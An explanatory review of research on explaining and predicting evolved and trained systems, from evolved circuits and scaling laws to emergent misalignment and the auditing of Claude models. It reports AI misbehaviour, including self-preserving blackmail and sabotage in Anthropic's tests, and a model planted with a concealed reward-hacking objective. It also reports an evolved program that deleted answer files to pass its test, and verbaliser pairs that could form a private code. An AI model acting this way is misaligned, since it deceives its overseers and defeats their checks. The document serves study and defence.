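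Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Layzell and another researcher, Bird, evolved circuits that produce oscillations and also had difficulty explaining exactly how the circuits worked.

The tone circuit's behaviour depends on the physical properties of one piece of silicon as well as on the 1,800 bits. A neural network's parameters, by contrast, give the same outputs on any computer, apart from small rounding differences. So although the circuit has just 32 working cells, it isn't a clear counterexample to Søgaard's claim that only large systems are opaque. It is good evidence that evolved hardware can be hard to explain, but weaker evidence about evolved software.

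### Every ancestor on record

When evolution happens entirely in software, researchers can record all of it. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) did this with "digital organisms", short programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. The first program had 50 instructions and could only copy itself. Programs that computed any of nine logic functions received extra processing time, which let them make more copies.

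The largest reward was for "equals", which is 1 when two inputs are the same and 0 when they differ. The only logical operation among the 26 available instructions was "not both". Computing "equals" takes at least five "not both" operations, along with other instructions that move the data.

Of 50 populations, each with 3,600 programs, 23 evolved "equals". In another 50 populations, the researchers rewarded "equals" but none of the simpler functions. None of these evolved it, even though they tried more programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million).

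Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of programs from start to finish. The "equals" function appeared at the 111th step, counting only generations in which a program differed from its parent. The first program that could compute it had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced each one in turn with a blank, a test that anyone with a copy of the program could have run, and found that "equals" needed 35 of the instructions, 22 of which were also needed for simpler functions.

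They could not have discovered what happened one step earlier, at step 110, when a mutation destroyed the program's ability to compute "not both" and cut its expected rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two programs ever had this version of the code. The harmful mutation was necessary for the next one to produce "equals". When the researchers reversed it in the program that first computed "equals", the new ability disappeared. In the 23 successful populations, the mutation just before the one that produced "equals" was harmful five times, and three of those five were necessary.

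This strongly supports Saphra's view that a structure's history can explain things about it that the finished version doesn't show. The evidence came from combining the record with an experiment, because the record alone was not enough to distinguish a necessary mutation from one that survived by luck.

The study also ran into a familiar problem with ablation: removing instructions one at a time can miss some that a program uses. One evolved program had partial backups, so this test found only 17 instructions for "equals", two fewer than in the shortest program the researchers could write themselves. Language models compensate for missing parts in much the same way, but the evolved programs were short enough for someone to notice the backups.

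### Solutions nobody intended

Some evolved designs have simple explanations that nobody expected. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects such cases from the researchers involved. In one experiment, researchers evolved neural networks to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. The researchers found that food and poison had always been presented alternately, and that the networks did the opposite of whatever had last been right, without identifying the objects. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

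Another group used a genetic algorithm to repair faulty programs, and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. Many candidates suddenly got perfect scores, but when the researchers read the programs, they found that they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the test gave every program a perfect score when there were no answers to compare.

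In both cases, inspection revealed a mistake in the test and the method that exploited it, but something odd had already made the researchers suspicious. Lehman and colleagues chose their examples from 90 submissions, all of which somebody had noticed, so the collection can't show how often such solutions go undetected.

### Evolved code that people can read

The mutations in these experiments were mostly blind changes to bits or instructions. In newer systems, a language model writes them. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that gives a language model an existing program, along with earlier attempts and their scores. The model suggests replacements for some lines. A scoring program supplied by the user then tests the modified program, and the system stores it for later rounds.

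One of the resulting programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Suppose a job would take a share c of a machine's free processors and a share m of its free memory. The machine's score is:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

The scheduler favours the machine with the highest score. For a job that needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory, three machines might compare like this:

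| Free processors | Free memory | c | m | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 GB | 0.50 | 0.50 | −3.0 |
| 8 | 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |
| 20 | 10 GB | 0.10 | 0.80 | −9.0 |

The third machine scores badly because the job would leave it with 18 free processors but only 2 gigabytes of memory, so few other jobs could use those processors. The terms m/c and c/m penalise this kind of imbalance, while c and m favour machines with more room. Novikov and colleagues report that the formula recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. Google chose it over a method based on neural networks because it performed better and was easier for engineers to interpret, debug and predict.

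Even in this short program, the variable names could mislead a reader. The code calls c and m "cpu_residual" and "mem_residual", but a residual is normally what is left over. Someone who trusted the names would think the formula favours machines that the job would nearly fill, when it does the opposite.

Reading the formula also doesn't explain why it suits Google's jobs better than the one it replaced. Google's engineers established that it was better by testing it on recent workloads that hadn't been used to evolve it, and then measuring its results in use. If the mix of jobs changed greatly, they would have to test it again.

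In mathematics, people may be able to read a program long before they can explain why it works. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They often had it evolve programs that search for a mathematical object, such as a dense packing of shapes. These programs are not easy to interpret, but mathematicians can study the objects that the programs find. The researchers also asked for programs that solve a problem at every size. For one problem about finite fields, AlphaEvolve produced a promising general construction, but tests at particular sizes could not show that it always worked. A second AI system, Deep Think, then proved that it did, and a third, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form that a computer could check. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026),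 mathematicians had to supply such arguments themselves.

Engineers can safely use a strange design if they prove or thoroughly check that it works. In *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's update on its system of that name, chief scientist Jeff Dean describes a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips. Engineers can verify that a digital circuit computes the right function even if its design seems unintuitive to them, as they did with an earlier change AlphaEvolve proposed.

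Readable code also doesn't show how much of an improvement came from a new idea. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded every program and prompt from 121 runs of four similar systems. They took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and adjusted only the numbers in them, using a standard optimiser and 24 tests each. In 13 of 15 cases, this matched or beat the best program from the whole run. Much of the later progress could therefore have come from tuning. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, which nobody could tell from the final program.

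### Explaining a design and predicting it

The complete record shows how "equals" arose in one population of digital organisms, but nobody could have predicted that route. The 23 lines that evolved "equals" took between 51 and 721 steps. None of the simpler functions was essential, since each was missing from at least one of the programs that came just before "equals". Lenski and colleagues could still make a more general prediction, that "equals" would evolve much less often without rewards for simpler functions. It never evolved without those rewards.

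Pelleriti and colleagues found a similar pattern in evolved code. They chose 36 programs that had each set a new best score in their run, and gave a language model each program's original prompt ten more times. The new programs nearly always ran and typically reached 76% of the original's score, but almost none was identical to it. Someone with the full record could therefore predict roughly how well the next program would score, but not what its code would be.

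People easily overlook this difference once they know the answer. Lehman and colleagues warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was. The experiment's designers had not thought that a network could exploit food and poison appearing in turn, though it seems obvious now. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts using AlphaEvolve had similar difficulty, spending many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would lead it to valid solutions. Georgiev and colleagues, however, usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem.

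An explanation found afterwards can still predict how the finished design will behave. Someone could predict that the networks would fail once the order was random if they knew that the networks did the opposite of what had last been right. Thompson and Layzell could predict that their circuit would remain stable, even though they didn't know how it measured time. Both predictions required a finished design to study, so they couldn't guide the search, but they could help someone decide whether to use the result.

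## Whether studying training lets developers predict behaviour

Thompson and Layzell already had a finished circuit when they predicted that it would remain stable. Developers of language models want to predict, before months of training, how low a model's loss will be, which tasks it will be able to do, and how it will act in situations unlike those in its training. They can forecast the loss quite accurately and particular abilities less reliably. They have mostly discovered how models act in new situations by testing them, and explained the results afterwards.

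### Forecasting the loss

Developers forecast the loss with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many smaller training runs. The rule that ten times the computing power lowers the loss by about a tenth comes from a 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted a more detailed formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

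L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the extra loss from the limited size of the model and of its data. Hoffmann's team estimated that E is 1.69, A is 406.4, B is 410.7, α is 0.34 and β is 0.28.

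DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. The formula suggested that a model a quarter of the size, trained on more text with a similar amount of computing power, would do better:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from size | Extra loss from data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

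DeepMind trained the smaller model, Chinchilla, and it did predict text better than Gopher. Chinchilla was over four times as large as any model used to fit the formula. The research group Epoch AI later found that Hoffmann's team had estimated the formula's constants badly. With Epoch's values, the predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a smaller difference that still favours Chinchilla.

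OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

These were real predictions, and making them didn't require understanding individual neurons. They are the best evidence that large networks have simple regularities, like those relating the temperature and pressure of a gas. But each forecast depended on the developer training the large model in much the same way as the small ones.

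### The loss starts falling faster

In November 2026 OpenAI released previously private figures for its models' average loss per token, also called "log-perplexity", in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress when they agree on safety standards.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The probability a model typically gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year at the old rate, and rises by about 17% a year at the new one.

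Standard scaling laws suggest that progress should slow down instead. With Hoffmann's exponents, ten times the computing power removes about 30% of the loss above E, if the developer divides the extra power well between a larger model and more data. A model with a loss 0.25 above E would improve by about 0.07 with the first tenfold increase but only about 0.05 with the second. If computing power grows at a steady rate, the loss should therefore fall a little less each year.

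The laws may still hold, because they relate the loss to computing power and data, while OpenAI's chart shows it by date. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) would like to see the same chart with computing power on the horizontal axis. A jump in computing power could explain part of the change, and so could better training methods, which the formula has no term for. To measure the effect of such improvements, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host, and Jerry Han trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026), they found that better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as efficient.

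The acceleration may also be a delayed improvement. The commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. On this account, OpenAI solved the problem around March 2026 and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A long flat period would make the later fall look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

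The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's posts, puts it at between four and ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly.

OpenAI's engineers may well have correctly predicted each new model's loss from smaller trials. An outsider in 2025 who knew only the formula and the old trend would have expected the slow decline to continue. Developers can therefore forecast the result of a training run they have already designed, but not how much their designs will improve over the next few years.

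### What a lower loss says about abilities

A developer that knows exactly what a model's loss will be still has to work out what the model will be able to do. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky responded to OpenAI's chart by saying that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki lists a related problem among the weaknesses of his own proposal. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) summarise it in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* as loss being detached from evaluations that people can act on.

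Loss and capability can be only loosely connected. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that has a model try tasks and strengthens whatever earned a reward. Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that one can use loss to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all.

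In 2026, OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster, but general measures of capability showed no matching change. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll, is that models also differ in how well they use additional text when they reason. An improvement in this skill can raise a model's test scores while its loss stays almost the same. Anyone forecasting abilities would then have to forecast both the loss and this skill.

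### Are sudden jumps in ability real?

Specific abilities can be harder to forecast than a general score, because some seem to appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected many examples of these "emergent abilities", which they defined as absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. GPT-3 models across a wide range of sizes scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. Extending the trend from the smaller models would not have predicted this rise.

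Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. If researchers give credit only when the whole answer is correct, the score is the chance for one digit multiplied by itself ten times:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
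|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The strict score hardly moves as the model improves steadily from 50% to 70%, then rises by more than half as the model goes from 90% to 99%. When Schaeffer's team rescored GPT-3's arithmetic with a measure that gave partial credit, the improvement became much smoother. They also found that over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests involved two kinds of score, neither of which gives partial credit. By scoring image-processing networks in a similar way, they made those networks seem to gain abilities suddenly too.

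This is strong evidence that the choice of score creates many of the jumps. However, people often care about the strict score. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a cyberattack with ten steps may fail if any step does. To predict such an ability, developers have to find the smooth measure beforehand and know how to convert it into the strict score.

Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI forecast how often it would solve a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI averaged the logarithms of the success rates, which change more smoothly than the rates themselves, and the forecast was accurate for most of the problems. It said some other abilities were still hard to predict.

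A smooth measure doesn't always remove the jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models of different sizes by their loss instead of their number of parameters. On several tests, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, and then they improved. The same happened with scores that gave partial credit. A developer who knew the threshold for an ability could forecast when a later model would gain it. But the researchers found the thresholds by looking at models on both sides of them, so this method doesn't help forecast an ability that no model has yet.

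Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, because researchers must predict how a model's probabilities for the wrong answers will change as well as its probability for the right one. The probability for the right answer might rise steadily from 20% to 30%, but if the model gives a wrong answer 35%, it still gets the question wrong. A small further change could put the right answer ahead. This difficulty helps explain why forecasts work better for some tests than others. Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed earlier results in 2025 and found that performance on particular tasks followed a simple predictable trend in only 39% of cases.

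Charlie Snell and colleagues showed in 2024 that fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, brings out some abilities in models otherwise too weak to show them. By fine-tuning small models on different amounts of data, they could in some cases predict an ability that would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power.

Each side is right about some abilities. Strict scoring can make steady progress look sudden, but induction heads do form abruptly, and Olsson's team saw the change in the loss, which is a smooth measure. The practical question now is whether researchers can find a measure for a given ability that starts to change early enough to warn them. Nanda and colleagues found such measures for the small network that learned to add, but they could define them only after working out the network's algorithm.

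### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

A model that can write secure code may still write insecure code, so a forecast of its abilities isn't enough to predict how it will behave. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which describes a surprising change in a model's behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with a security flaw without mentioning it. None of the examples discussed ethics, politics or AI.

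The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what a bored person could try. It sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi leaders or gave dangerous advice. How often it gave such answers depended heavily on the questions. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, as judged by another AI model, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. On a larger set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%.

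They trained other copies of the model to find out which part of the data mattered:

- One copy learned from secure code and did not become misaligned, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause the effect.
- Another learned from the same insecure code, but the user now asked for it openly, for example for a class on computer security. This copy did not become misaligned either, which suggests that the apparent deception mattered more than the flawed code.
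- A third learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain marker. It gave misaligned answers to about half of the eight questions when the marker was present, and almost never when it was absent.

The effect was also weaker in some models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model from Alibaba.

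Before publishing, Betley's team described the experiment to other researchers and asked what they expected. Most found the result highly surprising. This is unusually direct evidence about prediction because the researchers gave their expectations before they knew the result. They knew how fine-tuning works and could have read every example in the data, but most still didn't predict how the model would change.

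The controls let developers make limited predictions about similar cases. A model that learns to cause harm secretly may also become harmful elsewhere, but training on the same material is safer when the user in it has a good reason to request it. The controls don't explain what changed inside the model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that the narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. Other researchers thought the model had learned to play a different kind of character, and looked for that character in its activations.

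### Scoring the data before training

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tried to predict such changes from the training data. They introduced the "persona vector" in 2025, a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as being evil, flattering people or making things up. Their method needs only the trait's name and a short description:

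1. An AI model writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as to be cruel and to be kind, along with questions that might bring out the trait.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Another AI model checks which answers actually show the trait.
4. The researchers average the activations at one layer over the answers that show it, do the same for those that don't, and subtract:

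v = average(answers with the trait) − average(answers without it)

Lindsey's team made the list of numbers that suppressed Claude's recognition of tests in a similar way. But here the researchers used the vector to measure training data. For each example in a dataset, they recorded the model's activations on the answer it was about to learn, and on the answer it would have given anyway. They then measured how far the first lay from the second in the direction of v:

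score = average of (a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)) · v/‖v‖

Suppose the layer has only two neurons and v is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If the activations are (2, 3) for the training answer and (1, 1) for the model's own answer, the difference is (1, 2). The example's score is (1 × 3 + 2 × 4)/5, or 2.2. A score near 0 would mean the training answer shows about as much of the trait as the model's own answer does.

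The researchers tested this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using datasets that ranged from openly evil answers to insecure code and incorrect mathematics. Models trained on datasets with higher scores generally showed more of the trait. The researchers also measured how far the activations moved along the vector during training. The correlation between this movement and the strength of the trait was between 0.76 and 0.97, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Squared, these correlations mean that the movement accounts for between 58% and 94% of the variation in the trait between models.

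That second measurement can only be made after training, so it detects a change. The score for the data is a prediction, since a developer can calculate it before changing any weights. In a harder test, the team scored ordinary conversations between people and chatbots. Training on the high-scoring ones strengthened the trait, even after an AI judge had removed conversations that obviously showed it. The vectors can therefore find problems that someone reading the data would probably miss.

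But a developer has to choose the traits first. If anyone had calculated a vector for "evil" before Betley's experiment, the insecure code might have scored high on it. Nobody had a reason to do so, because nobody expected code to affect that trait. Vectors for one trait also correlated with changes in other traits, at between 0.34 and 0.86, so a short list of vectors might give some warning about traits not on it. A large developer could score every dataset for hundreds of traits, but it would need to know how high a score is dangerous.

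### A feature for villains

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after it was trained on harmful examples. Instead of choosing a trait beforehand, they looked for the features that had become more active, then tested which of these affected the model's behaviour.

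The most important feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model caused misaligned answers, and weakening it in a misaligned model reduced them. This is good causal evidence that narrow training makes the model behave more like the villains in its pretraining data. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored the model's good behaviour, even when these were unrelated to the examples that had caused the problem.

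OpenAI's researchers found the feature by comparing misaligned models with normal ones, so they could explain the misalignment only after it had appeared. They then trained other models on mixtures of correct and incorrect advice, and the feature sometimes became more active before their tests found any misaligned answers. A developer could use it as an early warning during training, but only for problems that involve the same feature.

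### Teaching a model to behave well

Developers face the same problem when they try to improve a model's behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in tests with fictional scenarios, usually to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to train Claude not to do this.

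They began with the most obvious method, generating thousands of scenarios like the test and training Claude Sonnet 4 on answers in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test only from 22% to 15%. They then used answers in which the assistant also discussed its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%. With almost three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%.

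Training on scenarios similar to those in this test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of situation. A developer who looked only at the test would therefore wrongly think the problem was nearly solved. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this makes the method risky, because it removes the evidence of a problem without removing much of the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than later models did.

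The researchers got the same improvement on the test from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size. It contained conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These conversations are quite unlike the test, because Claude is not in danger and doesn't take any actions. The model trained on them also did best on an older version of the separate audits.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour on the test |
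|---|---|
| None of the new data | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasons | About 3% |
| More scenarios with ethical reasons (85 million tokens) | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas (3 million tokens) | About 1% |

Small changes to the data could have a large effect. To produce the advice, Claude wrote an answer and then revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it should behave. Without the revision, the rate was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the advice was about the same kind of dilemma. Kutasov and colleagues repeatedly call their results surprising, including the finding that adding descriptions of software tools to unrelated training conversations helped. They often could not have predicted which data would work, although they could measure it afterwards.

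They also considered three explanations for the original problem: the safety training rewarded bad behaviour by mistake, training in other skills caused it, or the safety training left a gap. They now think the third is mostly right. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when the model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned about AI from pretraining, including science fiction. One piece of evidence is that the model misbehaved more in a test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

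This explanation did lead to a successful prediction. If the model was falling back on stories about bad AI, then training it on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about good AI should make it blackmail less often, even if those texts never mentioned blackmail. In one experiment, this training reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The researchers had predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

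The effect of a dataset also depends on what the model learned before it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values. No one could have predicted this difference from the fine-tuning data alone. But the result also means developers can use the earlier documents to influence what a model learns from later training.

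In December 2026 Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. With the insecure code, however, a narrow lesson spread to almost everything. A developer therefore can't assume that a good lesson will spread or that a bad one won't. Audits can measure how far a lesson has spread if the developer never trains on situations like those in the audits, but the developer can run them only after the model has learned the lesson.

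## Whether inspection finds hidden traits in the largest models

If developers can't predict what training will do to a model, they have to examine it afterwards. Behavioural tests may miss a trait that the model conceals or shows only when it doesn't recognise a test. Inspecting the model's internals might reveal such a trait, but finding nothing could also mean that the method doesn't work. Researchers therefore first try their methods on models in which they have planted a secret.

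### A model with a planted secret

Amodei's example of red and blue teams came from a study of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues published in March 2025. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as people would. The red team gave a Claude model the hidden objective of getting high scores from reward models, even when those scores were wrong.

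Researchers first trained a language model on documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 errors that all reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate and scoring responses lower when they advise seeing a doctor. The researchers then taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. It also exploited the other five, so it had probably learned the general aim of exploiting reward model errors rather than 47 separate habits.

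Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They used sparse autoencoders, searched the training data and tried unusual prompts. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

People can therefore find a hidden objective if they have full access. But no team had the weights without the data, so the result doesn't show how much looking inside the model helped. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on the training data. They cite later work by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, in which an AI agent did the investigation. The agent succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the made-up documents. The first autoencoder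 may have served mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating text.

That would be a serious weakness in practice, because the training data may not contain any text that describes the misbehaviour. For example, the models that learned to misbehave broadly from insecure code had no such text in their training examples.

A model may also try less hard to hide. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports a January 2026 study in which the company's usual pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage it overtly. Catching such a model is a useful minimum standard, but a covert saboteur would be a harder test.

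### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed natural language autoencoders partly to find hidden traits without the training data. Where a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a list of features, a natural language autoencoder rebuilds them from a few paragraphs of English:

1. The researchers run text through the model they want to study and record the residual stream, h, at one token in one layer.
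2. A copy of the model, called the verbaliser, receives h in place of one token of a fixed prompt. It writes a description of h.
3. Another copy, called the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces its own version of the numbers, ĥ. It has no layers beyond the one that h came from.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the error:

error = ‖h − ĥ‖²

Gradient descent can train the reconstructor directly, because the error changes smoothly with each of its weights. For the verbaliser, the error depends on which words it picks, and words can't be changed by small amounts, so the researchers train it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for low error.

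An ordinary copy of the model has never received numbers from its own middle layers as input, so it writes nonsense about them. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read a passage and imagined what a language model would be "thinking about" where the passage ended.

To score the result, the researchers compare the error with the error from always guessing the average of h:

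score = 1 − (error of ĥ)/(error of the average)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstruction gives 0.15, the score is 0.70. The summaries alone brought the score to 0.3–0.4, and full training raised it to 0.6–0.8.

### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

The verbaliser and the reconstructor learn together, so they could develop a private code. Suppose the verbaliser wrote about apples whenever the model recognised a test and about bananas whenever it didn't. The reconstructor could learn what each fruit stood for and rebuild h accurately, but a person reading the descriptions would learn nothing about tests.

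Something like this happened in early experiments without the summaries, when some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers checked the finished versions by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor depends little on exact wording or order. A code based on subject matter would survive translation, since "pomme" works as well as "apple". But the descriptions agree well with the features that sparse autoencoders find, which makes such a code unlikely.

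False details are a more common problem. When the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description included the false claim that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle. Such a detail barely lowers the score if the reconstructor ignores it. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing a true claim usually increased the error more than removing a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. False claims also didn't become rarer during training. The researchers therefore trusted general themes more than details, and trusted claims more when they recurred at several tokens.

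An auditor needs to know what the model has inferred or intends, but claims about this are harder to check than claims about the passage, which anyone can check by reading it. The verbaliser is a whole language model, so it can add guesses of its own. If h contained only the information that the text was about blackmail, the verbaliser might add that this was probably a test, even if the model under study had not made that connection. A linear probe only adds up weighted activations, so it is much less able to add information that h does not contain.

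Researchers can test a description by editing it. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", which it normally completed with a rhyme on "rabbit". The description of h at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added a multiple of the difference to the residual stream:

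v = ĥ(edited) − ĥ(original)

The model then rhymed on "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is good evidence that the description captured a plan the model was using. It isn't evidence that the description was complete, because replacing h entirely with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme.

### The planted secret again

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then returned to the hidden objective, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in the same way. The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent found the objective in 12% to 15% of attempts when it had the new tool but no training data, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Without the tool, it succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability methods.

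In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the descriptions at each point in the answer. Some referred to the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The autoencoder had trained only on general text, without the made-up documents.

This is the best evidence that inspection can find a hidden objective without its source, though the researchers had advantages that an ordinary auditor would lack. They knew from earlier work which layer to examine. An autoencoder trained on a later layer described some of the model's odd habits but never connected them with reward models. The verbaliser also started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, which a developer could make too. Its weights therefore contained what that model had learned about the Oxford study, and some of its descriptions may have come from there rather than from h.

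Another AI model scored the agent's reports, and the researchers had changed its instructions to credit evidence from inside the model being inspected. The change was reasonable, because the old instructions undervalued such evidence, but it helps the kind of report that the new tool produces.

With a success rate of 12%, the agent would have a 92% chance of finding the objective at least once in 20 independent attempts. But on average about 18 of the 20 reports would miss it, and a developer who didn't know the answer would have to work out which reports to believe.

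Agents that could search the right part of the training data did well without the new tool. Those given only the pretraining text often searched for "reward model" and found the made-up documents almost at once. Those given all the data did worse because they mostly searched the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause.

### Auditing Claude Opus 4.6

Haiku is Anthropic's smallest type of model. The company has used natural language autoencoders on much larger models before release, but nobody had planted a secret in those, so researchers had to confirm their findings in other ways.

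They did this most convincingly for an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case the descriptions referred to Russian even before the question mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers guessed that its training data contained questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

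Another case looked like dishonesty. The researchers gave the model a sum whose answer is 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the sum before using the calculator. They referred to deception only when the model gave its answer, but if it had planned to deceive, one would expect such references earlier. A separate method, which estimates how strongly one feature influences another, also showed the model relying more on its own earlier answer than on the calculator's.

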